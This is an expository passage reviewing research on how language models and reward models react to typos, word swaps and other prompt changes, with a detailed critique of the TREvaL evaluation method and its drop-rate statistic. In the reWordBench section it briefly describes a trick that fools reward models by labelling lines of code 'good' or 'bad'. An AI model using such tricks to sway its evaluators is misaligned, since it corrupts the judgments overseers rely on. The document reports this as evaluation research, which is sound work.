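An average drop conceals whether a model fails the same questions every time or different ones with each wording. Romanou and colleagues separate these by splitting the variance of the model's results. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model answers question *i* correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all *n* questions. A quantity that is 1 with frequency *p* and 0 otherwise has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. It splits into two parts:

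$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt brittleness}}$$

The item part equals the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, and the prompt part equals $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$. Their sum is $\bar p - \bar p^2$, because the average of $p_i^2$ cancels. This is a case of the law of total variance. The item part is large if some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The prompt part is large if the model answers the same question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others.

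Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Right answers | Share right | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The overall share of correct answers is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The prompt part is the average of the variances within the two questions, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125. The item part is 0.0625, because each question's share of correct answers is 0.25 from the overall share, and 0.25² = 0.0625. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total variance, 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

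By this measure, wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares cover all four groups of changes, including the quotation marks that greatly reduced the performance of some open models, so they do not estimate sensitivity to typos alone.

A high score also does not necessarily mean that a model is unreliable in use. A model could answer 98 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other two correctly in half the wordings. It would be right 99% of the time, but its brittleness score would be about 50%, because the score is a share of the total variance, which is very small here. The score also treats a wording that corrects a wrong answer the same as one that makes a right answer wrong.

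Romanou and colleagues calculated the same share for each benchmark and found that wording accounted for over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models now perform similarly on these tests, leaving robustness as the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA consists of very hard science questions, so guessing may explain its result just as well. A model that guesses afresh for every wording would, in the long run, have a brittleness score of 100%, because no question is reliably easier for it than another.

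The researchers also ran each wording only once, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In the example, the model might answer question B correctly half the time regardless of wording. The paper's full derivation has a third term for this variation between runs, but with a single run per wording, it can't be separated from the prompt part. The researchers therefore call their figure an upper bound on the effect of wording. They set Claude's temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in its choice of tokens but does not guarantee identical replies.

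Repeating the runs would settle the matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), whose approach Brittlebench resembles, measures the variation between runs directly by asking the same model the same question again with a new random seed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the question, the wording and the repeated run as three separate sources of variance.

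### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A changed prompt can also alter the form of an answer without making it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier papers arose this way, because of two common scoring methods. Log-likelihood scoring takes the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without using a written reply. Rigid answer matching requires a fixed form of words, so on one reading test "Fifty years" earns only half marks if the stored answer is "50 years".

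The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. They scored the results by the usual methods and then again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings settled down too. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues compared the order in which the models finished:

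| Benchmark | Average rank correlation, usual scoring | Average rank correlation, model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows cover the same four open models under both methods. The usual scoring was already good on MATH because its program recognizes equivalent forms of an expression. Three students marked 3,600 answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's.

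The hand-marked results also varied with the template. Only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA only 52% did. Average accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled, much as they did when Tran swapped "their" and "there". The paper's claim holds for average scores and, on some benchmarks, for rankings, but it is too strong for individual answers.

The experiment also provides little evidence about typos, because the templates never alter the wording of the question. A judge can recognize a correct answer in an unusual form, but this doesn't help when a model misreads a word and chooses the wrong option.

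For multiple-choice questions, Brittlebench has the model write a reply and uses a program to extract the letter from a marked field, rather than using log-likelihoods. Rigid matching could still distort the scores, and it almost certainly affects some of the padding results. With worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33% to 11%. Guessing among four or five options would score at least 20%, so many of the replies must have lacked a letter the program could extract.

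The evidence is less direct for word-level changes. The three changes used in the chain-of-thought test lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but by only 2.8 points in that test when Claude answered without chain-of-thought. For that test, Romanou and colleagues had excluded questions for which their program could not find an answer, so unreadable replies may account for part of Claude's loss in the main results. However, the test also appears to pool all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight and could explain some of the difference. The share of unreadable replies under each change would show how much they contributed to the loss.

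### Typos against swapped words

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on typos and on swaps of neighbouring words, a change Brittlebench does not make. The models had to sort 500 short requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as asking about an alarm. The study concentrated on the 28 models that got more than 30% right on clean requests.

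Swapping neighbouring words lowered these models' accuracy by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. Typos lowered it by 1.3 to 25.9 points, with the smallest drop for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its predecessor, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had the highest accuracy on unaltered prompts but lost 11.7 points with typos. Removing punctuation made almost no difference. Lowercasing changed no model's score, probably because the requests were already in lower case.

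Swapping words leaves a request's vocabulary intact, so "alarm an set" still points to the right category. This task may therefore understate the harm from swaps, since word order matters more in a sentence like "the dog bit the man". In a request of about seven words, a typo can damage the one word that identifies the category. The differences between models are harder to explain. Ganesh and colleagues used one random set of typos, so a repeat might shift the exact figures, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between a loss of 1 point and a loss of 26. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the largest loss. It had been trained to reason at length but had only 20 tokens for its reply, which may have made its result worse.

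Size does not explain the spread either, because the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models tested are the same size. *LANTERN* (2026), another test of noisy questions, also found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness to typos, and the pattern varied by dataset. Instruction tuning raised the average score on unaltered prompts by 1 to 10 points in all six matched pairs that Ganesh's team could compare, but they did not make the same comparison for prompts with typos.

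### Ignoring changes that matter

Unlike the edits discussed so far, some small edits change the task, so a model should change its answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested this on six commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 50 programming problems from the practice website LeetCode. They edited each problem in up to ten cumulative steps, collected 11,853 programs and ran them on the tests for the original problem. If a program passed after an edit that changed the task, the model had probably solved the familiar original problem instead of the edited one.

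One kind of edit reversed a key word, such as changing "max" to "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs failed the original tests, so the models seem to have ignored the change in nearly half the cases. Another kind replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, and 56% of the programs still passed the original tests. For example, one problem about counting runs of non-space characters was edited to say "phonemes" (units of sound) instead of "characters", but every model still wrote the program for characters.

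The third kind of edit deleted text. Ismailov and Asanova report that 85% of programs still passed after 90% of the problem text was deleted. Their description of the method implies a smaller cut, since removing 10% of the remaining words ten times would delete about 65%. Either way, the models could not have been relying on the problem text alone. The prompt still included the name of the function to write, which often revealed the task. The pass rate fell to 65% when a neutral name replaced it.

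The 54% figure is only a rough measure of attention to the edit. A program can fail the original tests because the model adapted correctly or because the code is wrong, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. Some edited problems may also have kept the same answers as the originals, so a program could pass the original tests even if the model took the edit into account. Because LeetCode problems are public, the models had probably seen many of them in training, which would make them more likely than usual to give the familiar solution.

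Models fail in the same way on less familiar material. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four commercial models on recent news. They answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. When each question contained one false detail, such as the wrong person or date, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%, close to the 17% or so expected from guessing among the six options.

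A model that reads "vejonica" as "veronica" replaces what the user typed with something more likely. This is correct for a typo but wrong if the user typed "min" deliberately. None of Brittlebench's changes is meant to alter the correct answer, so its results cannot distinguish a model that handles both cases correctly from one that overlooks all small edits.

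## TREvaL: scoring open answers with a reward model

Scoring against a stored answer is easy, but it works only for questions that have one. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests also miss some of the damage, because a model can give the right short answer after understanding only part of the question. Their alternative, TREvaL (Reward Model for Reasonable Robustness Evaluation), asks for long answers and uses a reward model to grade them. They released it as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They also used it to argue that instruction tuning and RLHF make models more fragile, a conclusion that depends on whether TREvaL measures robustness well.

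### What a stored answer can miss

Wang and colleagues sort questions into three kinds:

| Kind | What counts as an answer | Example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | One of a few listed options | Is this film review positive or negative? | Accuracy |
| Open-ended | A short reply, usually with one right answer | When is Christmas Day? | Accuracy, or overlap with the stored answer |
| Open | A longer reply with no single right version | What is the meaning of veronica in English? | Needs a judge |

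The names are confusing, since most people would call the last kind open-ended.

The TREvaL paper argues that accuracy on closed questions is a coarse measure. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 90% on a clean question and 55% on a misspelled one. It picks the same option both times, so its accuracy doesn't change even though the typo made the right answer less likely. A long answer has more places where a misreading can show.

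In one example from the TREvaL paper, Beaver-7B, a small model tuned with RLHF, answered the original question about veronica by saying that it is a female name meaning "true image". When two words in the question were swapped, the model again gave "true image" but wrongly added that the name is a variation of Victoria. A test that only checks for the stored answer "true image" would pass both replies.

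The argument is sound, but the preprint doesn't measure how much damage labelled benchmarks miss. That would require testing the same models with the same perturbations on both labelled benchmarks and open questions, and the experiments use only open questions. Hua and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that rigid scoring exaggerates fragility. Both complaints can be right, because a program that checks for a fixed answer can fail a correct reply in an unusual form and pass a reply that contains the answer but is otherwise wrong. In the preprint's abstract, Wang and colleagues wrote that labelled datasets do not align with what models can generate. In the journal version's abstract, they write a little more cautiously that these datasets are "potentially ignoring" it, but their claim about fine-tuning is unchanged.

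### From search queries to scores

The questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into Google. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the many queries that have a single factual answer, so they had Beaver-7B answer 5,600 questions from the dataset, ranked the questions by answer length, and kept 1,000.

Answer length is a poor guide to whether a question is open. One of the printed examples is a riddle about an Islamic scholar and mathematician who died in 1131, which has one right answer, Omar Khayyam. It was presumably included because Beaver gave a long, wordy answer.

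Choosing questions by the length of Beaver's answers may also bias the results against Beaver. Some of those answers were long by chance, and any change to the prompt, even a harmless one, would tend to bring them back to a more usual length. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, Beaver's scores will then fall for a reason unrelated to understanding. The other models' answers were not selected this way, so this effect should be smaller for them. Sampling new answers to the unchanged prompts after choosing the questions would remove most of the bias.

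Each question then gets three kinds of change at three levels, which affect 10%, 20% and 33% of the sentence. For misspellings, the percentages seem to refer to characters, because the heaviest version of the veronica question, "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english?", damages six of the eight words. For swaps and synonyms, they seem to refer to words. 10% of an eight-word question is less than one word, and at that level the swapped and synonym versions of the veronica question are identical to the original. Search queries are short, so this probably happened to many of the others.

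Wang and colleagues describe the swaps as exchanges of words that are close together, but in the heaviest version of the example, "veronica the is meaning of what in english?", the first word has changed places with the sixth. The documentation for *TREvaL*, the team's released code, lists BERT-Attack as the basis of the synonym step, which explains replacements such as "that" for "of". In one altered version of the riddle, the date of death became 115.

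Seven models answered the clean and altered questions. Three are successive stages of the same model. Llama-7B is the base model, Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after instruction tuning, and Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B after RLHF. The other four are Llama-2-7B and the Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Two other models from the Beaver project score the replies. The reward model scores how helpful a reply is, and the cost model scores how harmful it is, so a lower cost is better. Beaver is therefore scored by models from its own project, and its training had probably already pushed its clean answers towards what such models rate well.

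For each model, Wang and colleagues averaged the rewards over the 1,000 questions and calculated the drop rate. These are the average rewards for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 63.6 on clean questions:

| Change | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 60.6 | 55.9 | 49.9 |
| Swapped words | 63.8 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| Synonyms | 63.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 |

Misspelling lowered the reward by up to 22%, while neither of the other two changes lowered it by as much as 3%. The model's overall drop rate of 5.0% is the plain average of the nine drop rates, and misspellings account for 85% of it, so it mostly measures tolerance for typos. Size made no clear difference among the chat models, whose overall drop rates were 5.4%, 6.3% and 5.0% from smallest to largest.

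All these models date from 2023, and newer ones can handle much more heavily corrupted text. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* reports that many current models perform notably well even when nearly every word has its letters shuffled.

### What the judges reward

Averages over 1,000 questions say little about whether the scores track the quality of an answer. The appendix to the preprint prints Beaver's replies to the veronica question, with the reward for each:

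| Prompt | What Beaver replied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| what is the meaning of veronica in english? | A female name of Latin origin, "true image" | 42.3 |
| what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh? | Vejonica is a small village in Serbia | 30.6 |
| what ss the mdaniiw of ueronica inu edgyish? | A definition of "unique" | 25.5 |
| wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english? | A question about the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words | 13.9 |
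| what is in meaning of veronica the english? | A girl's name, "true image", a variation of Victoria | 35.7 |
| veronica the is meaning of what in english? | An explanation of the pronoun "what" | 21.5 |
| what is the meaning that veronica in english? | A female name of Latin origin, "true image" | 31.9 |
| what is the meaning : veronica in english? | A female name, "true image", a variant of Virginia | 42.4 |

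The reward model scores the extremes correctly. Replies that don't address the question at all score lowest, and the clean reply scores near the top. The scores in between are hard to defend. The reply to the version with "that" is correct and hardly differs from the clean reply, apart from leaving out one doubtful sentence about short forms. Yet its reward was a quarter lower, and only 1.3 points above that of the reply about the Serbian village. The reply that wrongly derives the name from Virginia scored slightly higher than the clean one.

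Length and fluency seem to raise the score considerably. Asked for five security tools against computer crime, Beaver wrote a detailed list that scored 91.7. After a synonym or swap altered the question, it gave a shorter list of five sensible measures that scored 40.8, a drop rate of 56%. Many readers would be happy with either list. On the riddle, an answer giving just the wrong name, "Al-Battani", scored 25.9, while a long first-person reply that never named anyone and claimed to have written two histories that date from after 1131 scored 59.3. So TREvaL can score a change of style as a loss of understanding and can miss a false statement in a well-written answer. The second failing is a problem for a method meant to catch what labelled benchmarks miss.

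The cost model looks worse. When misspellings made Beaver answer the question about computer crime with "Nine hoops are used in a game of croquet", the answer's cost rose from 19.8 to 45.3. The sentence about the village in Serbia raised the cost of the veronica answer by 62%. Neither sentence could harm anyone, so the cost model must be responding to something else, perhaps irrelevance. Wang and colleagues also warn that their test is poorly suited to measuring harmlessness because it includes no prompts meant to provoke a harmful reply, so their harmlessness figures are better left aside.

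A few examples don't show how often the judges make mistakes, and errors in both directions may partly cancel out over 1,000 questions. But if the judges systematically score longer answers higher, and misspelled questions tend to get shorter answers, those errors would not cancel out.

### Which prompt the judge receives

A reward model scores a prompt and a reply together, so evaluators must choose whether to pair the reply to a misspelled question with the original prompt or the misspelled one. Wang and colleagues describe giving the reward model each perturbed prompt with its own answer. The reward model therefore receives "vejonica" too, and a reply about a place called Vejonica is a fair answer to that prompt. This may be why the reply about the village scored so well.

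Write *x* for the clean prompt and *y* for the reply to it, and *x′* and *y′* for the perturbed prompt and its reply. The measured fall in reward then has two parts:

$$r(x,y)-r(x',y') = \underbrace{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}_{\text{the reply got worse}} + \underbrace{r(x,y')-r(x',y')}_{\text{the judge's prompt changed}}$$

Only the first part concerns the model under test. The second compares the judge's scores for the same reply under two prompts, and would be zero if typos in the prompt didn't affect those scores. It can be positive or negative. If the judge scores a misreading too highly because it was given the same garbled prompt, the drop in score will understate the damage to the reply. The scores can also show damage that didn't occur, if the judge gives lower scores whenever the prompt contains typos.

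Training a reward model doesn't limit the size of the second part. The usual loss compares two replies to the same prompt, so any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels out. A reward model could score every reply to a misspelled prompt 10 points lower and fit its training data equally well. Such offsets usually aren't random, but the loss doesn't penalize them.

An example in the appendix suggests that the text around a reply can affect its score considerably. Llama-2-7B-chat explained what it means to cross the rainbow bridge, once from the bare question and once with the question inside a conversation template ("BEGINNING OF CONVERSATION", then markers for user and assistant). The two replies share most of their sentences, but one scored 73 and the other 52.3. That gap is larger than the 12.6 points the model lost on average from the heaviest misspelling. The lower-scoring reply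 attributes the idea to a book by a veterinarian called Eckhart Tolle, which may explain some of the difference.

Wang and colleagues dropped the template for the Llama-2 models because the models had begun to write the user's lines as well as their own. This fix was sensible, but it means the Llama-2 and Beaver models received differently formatted prompts, so comparing rewards between the two families is unreliable.

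The simplest remedy is to score both replies against the clean prompt, which removes the second part and any offset. This can unfairly penalize a model when a perturbation changes the question. For example, "Veronica the is meaning of what in english?" can be read as a question about the word "what", and a model that answered that question would get a low score. But such a perturbation does not preserve meaning, so it should not be in the test anyway.

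### A percentage without a fixed zero

TREvaL reports its results as drop rates, and a drop rate needs a zero that means something. Accuracy has one, because zero means no right answers. A preference-trained reward has none, because its training fixes only the differences between scores. With a constant *c* added to every score, the drop rate becomes

$$D_c = \frac{(\text{clean}+c)-(\text{perturbed}+c)}{\text{clean}+c} = \frac{\text{clean}-\text{perturbed}}{\text{clean}+c}$$

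The numerator stays the same and the denominator can be almost anything. Under the heaviest misspelling, Llama-7B fell from 22.6 to 15.7 and Alpaca-7B from 37.2 to 27.7. The drop rates depend on the constant like this:

| Constant added to every reward | Llama-7B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| 20 | 16.2% | 16.6% |
| −13.9 | 79.3% | 40.8% |

The base model looks more fragile in the published scores. Adding any constant above about 16.1 to every reward makes the instruction-tuned model look more fragile instead, without changing the ranking of any pair of replies. The last row puts the zero at 13.9, the reward for answering the veronica question with a remark about pictures and words. This zero is at least as defensible as the published one, because a useless reply then scores zero. It more than doubles the base model's drop rate. The base model, Llama-7B,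 also averaged only 22.6 on clean questions, below the 26.7 that Beaver got for the croquet sentence, so much of what Llama wrote must have been close to worthless even before the prompts were changed.

Wang and colleagues partly recognized this problem. They write that absolute scores don't indicate robustness because the judges learned from rankings, and they conclude that only the drop rate does. But the drop rate divides by an absolute score, so it has the same problem. They also normalized the raw scores without giving the formula. Multiplying all scores by the same number would not affect a drop rate, but normalizing usually shifts them as well, which moves the zero point and changes the drop rate.

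The rainbow-bridge example has the same defect on a small scale. Heavy misspelling cut the reward by 38 points without the template and by 36.5 with it, but the drop rates are 52% and 70% because the reply with the template started from a lower reward. Without the template, the model began by asking for the correct spelling, which was a reasonable response to "ceross tneover" but did not earn a higher reward.

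The absolute drop avoids the arbitrary zero. It even copes with the judge's receiving the perturbed prompt, so long as the aim is to compare two models. For models *A* and *B* that answer the same prompts, the difference between their drops is

$$[r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)]-[r(x',y'_A)-r(x',y'_B)]$$

Each bracket compares two replies to the same prompt, so offsets cancel. If the normalization only stretched and shifted the scores, Alpaca lost 9.5 points on this measure under the heaviest misspelling and Llama lost 6.9. That reverses the published order, but it doesn't clearly show that Alpaca is less robust, because a model whose answers are nearly worthless has little quality to lose, and ten points at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same change in quality as ten points at the top.

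### How robust the judges are

A judge that is sensitive to small changes would add noise to all of these measures. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested for this sensitivity in ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test. Seven of them score each reply, and the other three are language models that name one reply as better. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one, and a model is right if it picks the better reply, so guessing gets 50%. Wu's team applied 28 kinds of change to these items and counted how often the models were still right.

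The typos went into the prompt and into both replies. In the most realistic version, 30% of words had a letter replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard. These are the shares of correct rankings for four of the ten:

| Reward model | Clean | Neighbouring-key typos | One word deleted | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 87% | 89% | 75% |
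| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83% | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75% | 81% | 76% | 65% |

Half the models lost 5 points or less to typos, and one of them improved. A 27-billion-parameter model lost the most, 17 points, so even a large model can be vulnerable. Paraphrases lowered most of these models' scores more than typos did. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases and could have fixed whatever had made the worse reply worse. Deliberate tricks lowered scores far more. Adding the comment "bad" after each line of the better program and "good" after each line of the worse one reduced the second model in the table from 93% to 22% on programming items.

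More worrying for TREvaL, Wu and colleagues found that some changes barely affected the rankings of replies but still shifted their raw scores a great deal. If the scores of both replies fall together, their ranking stays the same. But TREvaL compares a score from before the change with one from after it, so it would count this shared fall as damage to the language model. Wu and colleagues did not test TREvaL's own reward model, which is older, and there is no particular reason to think it is more stable than the ten they tested.

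Wu's team also found a way to train steadier reward models. Alongside each reply *y* with its human score *s*, they gave the model a paraphrase *ỹ* of the reply and penalized it for scoring the two differently:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

A larger *α* puts more weight on consistency. On ordinary conversations, the penalty reduced the average drop in accuracy across all the changes from 15.3 points to 7.9. Adding the paraphrases to the training data as extra examples reduced it only to 12.2. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered conversations from 93.6% to 90.5%, but raised it on altered ones from 78.3% to 82.6%. The gains extended to typos and other changes not seen in training. A reward model trained this way would suit TREvaL better, although the penalty covers paraphrased replies, while TREvaL alters prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts instead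 had worked less well in early trials.

Counting correct rankings can hide damage to a reward model, as accuracy does for language models. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the reward model's confidence, $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. This is the quantity inside the training loss, read as the probability that the model assigns to the better reply. If typos shrink the gap between the two scores from 2 to 1, the ranking is still right, but the confidence falls from 88% to 73%. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the confidence unchanged, so it doesn't depend on where the reward scale has its zero.

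The audit then tests whether a fall in confidence is systematic. For each item *i*, it subtracts the perturbed confidence from the clean confidence to get Δ*ᵢ*. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. To check whether chance could explain the result, the audit flips the sign of each difference at random and recomputes the test statistic, over many rounds. If the perturbation had no effect, clean and perturbed confidence would be interchangeable and the flips would make no difference on average. The p-value is (*c* + 1)/(*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of rounds and *c* is the number that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

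Zang and colleagues test each reward model under ten kinds of change. In ten independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly steady model would have a 40% chance of failing at least one, so they apply a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms. A reward model fails only if the result is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a chosen margin.

The second condition is there because a large dataset can make a trivial effect significant, but an effect size in standard deviations only partly solves that problem. If confidence fell by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, the effect size would be 2, which looks enormous for such a small fall. The average fall in confidence is easier to interpret, and Zang and colleagues use it when they define what makes a reward model suitable.

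In slides for the 2026 ICML conference, Zang, Wei and colleagues report that most reward models had their own particular weaknesses, and that changes to the style of replies were a greater risk than noise in users' prompts. This is mildly reassuring about giving a reward model misspelled prompts, but less so about the replies it scores, because a language model may answer a garbled question in a different style as well as with different content, as Beaver did with its shorter list of security measures. Zang, Wei and colleagues also found reward models steadier on objective subjects than on subjective ones, which is a concern for TREvaL because it set out to avoid questions with one right answer.

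The same confidence formula could replace TREvaL's drop rate. The reward model would score the replies to the clean and misspelled prompts, *y* and *y′*, both as answers to the clean prompt *x*. The average of σ(*r(x,y)* − *r(x,y′)*) would then estimate how often the reward model prefers *y*. A value of 50% would mean no damage on average. This calculation requires the raw rewards for each question, since σ gives a meaningful probability only on the scale used to train the reward model. The result would still reflect any bias the reward model has toward long answers.

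## What TREvaL found before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues claim that the robustness of a model's helpfulness tends to fall as the model goes through SFT and RLHF, based on evidence from two families of models. Each average below covers the nine combinations of change and level, and the drops in points are calculated from the published rewards.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Clean reward | Average drop rate | Average drop in points |
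|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 22.6 | 7.81% | 1.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | SFT | 37.2 | 7.80% | 2.9 |
| Beaver-7B | SFT, then RLHF | 43.2 | 10.98% | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 50.2 | 4.89% | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SFT and RLHF | 60.8 | 5.41% | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | SFT and RLHF | 62.5 | 6.26% | 3.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | SFT and RLHF | 63.6 | 5.02% | 3.2 |

Neither family quite fits the claim. In the first, SFT did not change the average drop rate, and the whole increase came with RLHF. In the second, Wang and colleagues note that Alpaca did about as well as Llama, but they still describe Llama, the pretrained model, as the most robust in its family. The similarity between the two models' results also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

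The effects of SFT and RLHF can't be separated in the second family, because its chat models had undergone both and no SFT-only version was tested. The increase at 7B is also only half a percentage point. The larger chat models had no base model of the same size for comparison, so the effect of tuning can't be measured from their results. The PromptBench team had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same pair of 7B models, on a sentiment task.

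The claim has more support when the loss is measured in reward points, because the loss grows at every fine-tuning step in both model families, including the SFT step from Llama to Alpaca. But a model with a higher clean reward also has more points to lose.

### Which changes did the damage

The averages combine three kinds of change that behaved differently. These are the drop rates for each kind, averaged over the three levels:

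| Model | Misspelling | Swapped words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 19.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 15.4% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Beaver-7B | 22.1% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 12.1% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

Alpaca ties with Llama because SFT reduced the share of reward lost to misspellings but increased the share lost to swaps and synonyms, and the two effects cancel out. The share lost to swaps and synonyms rises steadily across the first family, which is the best support for the claim that each stage reduces robustness somewhat. But in Llama-2, tuning barely changed the share lost to either, and misspellings account for the overall increase.

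The misspelling results depend heavily on how bad the misspelling is:

| Model | Lightest | Middle | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 10.2% | 18.6% | 30.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | 6.7% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Beaver-7B | 9.7% | 22.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3.5% | 12.2% | 20.7% |

At the lightest level, the base model had the highest drop rate in both families. This level is the closest to ordinary typing, though most people type more accurately. In the Llama-2 family, the evidence against tuning depends on one condition, the heaviest misspelling. Over the other eight conditions, the average drop rate is 4.1% for the base model and 3.5% for the chat version.

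In that one condition, Llama-2-7B's reward rose slightly, from 44.2 to 44.6, as the misspelling went from the middle level to the heaviest. The model is unlikely to have understood more questions when more of the text was misspelled. The 44.6 is also higher than the 43.2 that Beaver received on clean questions, perhaps partly because the two models' prompts were formatted differently. But the reward model might also give Llama-2-7B about 44 for fluent text that doesn't answer the question, in which case the base model could have lost only about six points.

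### More to lose, or less understanding

The tuned models still gave better answers to damaged questions than the base models did. With the heaviest misspelling, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 48.2 against its base model's 44.6, and Beaver scored 28.4, more than Llama-7B scored on clean questions. But the advantage from tuning shrank. RLHF put Beaver 6.0 points ahead of Alpaca on clean questions but only 0.7 ahead on the most heavily misspelled ones.

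A smaller advantage need not mean that RLHF made the model worse at reading typos. Suppose a reply that addresses the question earns *g* on average, a reply that misses it earns *b*, and misspelling makes the model miss a share *m* of the questions. If the model addresses every clean question, then

$$\text{absolute drop} = m\,(g-b), \qquad \text{drop rate} = m\left(1-\frac{b}{g}\right)$$

Both quantities rise with *g*. RLHF could therefore increase them just by improving the replies to questions that the model understands, with *m* unchanged. How much of Beaver's result this explains depends on *b*. The printed replies that had nothing to do with the question earned between 13.9 (the remark about pictures and words) and 26.7 (the croquet sentence). Taking values near each end gives these estimates of *m*:

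| Assumed reward for a reply that misses | Model | Lightest | Middle | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Alpaca-7B | 11% | 22% | 41% |
| 14 | Beaver-7B | 14% | 33% | 51% |
| 26 | Alpaca-7B | 22% | 46% | 85% |
| 26 | Beaver-7B | 24% | 56% | 86% |

With the lower value, RLHF made the model miss noticeably more of the misspelled questions. With the higher value, the two models are almost equal except in the middle column. The calculation is crude, since real replies can be partly relevant, and a useless reply from Beaver may not score the same as one from Alpaca. Still, it shows that the drop rate could rise from 7.8% to 11% with a fairly small loss of understanding.

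The same reasoning applies more strongly to the SFT step. Llama-7B's clean answers scored no better than some irrelevant ones, so its small losses are weak evidence of robustness. If a base model often ignores the question, swapping two words in the question is unlikely to lower its score much. This could explain part of the increase in losses from Llama to Alpaca on swaps and synonyms.

### Confounds at the RLHF step

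Most of the evidence for the claim comes from Beaver, whose result is also the most vulnerable to bias. Wang and colleagues chose the 1,000 questions based on the length of Beaver's answers to the original wording, so its scores could fall merely because its answers to the altered wording returned to a normal length.

The synonym results give a rough upper limit on this effect. At the highest level, synonyms changed most questions enough to prompt a new answer, and Beaver lost 2.9 points. If synonyms did not improve the answers, the return to normal length accounts for at most that much. The limit is not strict, because a badly misspelled question produces a more different answer and may undo more of the original luck. But with the heaviest misspelling, Beaver lost 14.8 points and Alpaca 9.5, and selection probably cannot explain the whole 5.3-point gap. It could easily explain why Beaver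 lost slightly more than Alpaca to synonyms, 1.6 points against 1.0 on average.

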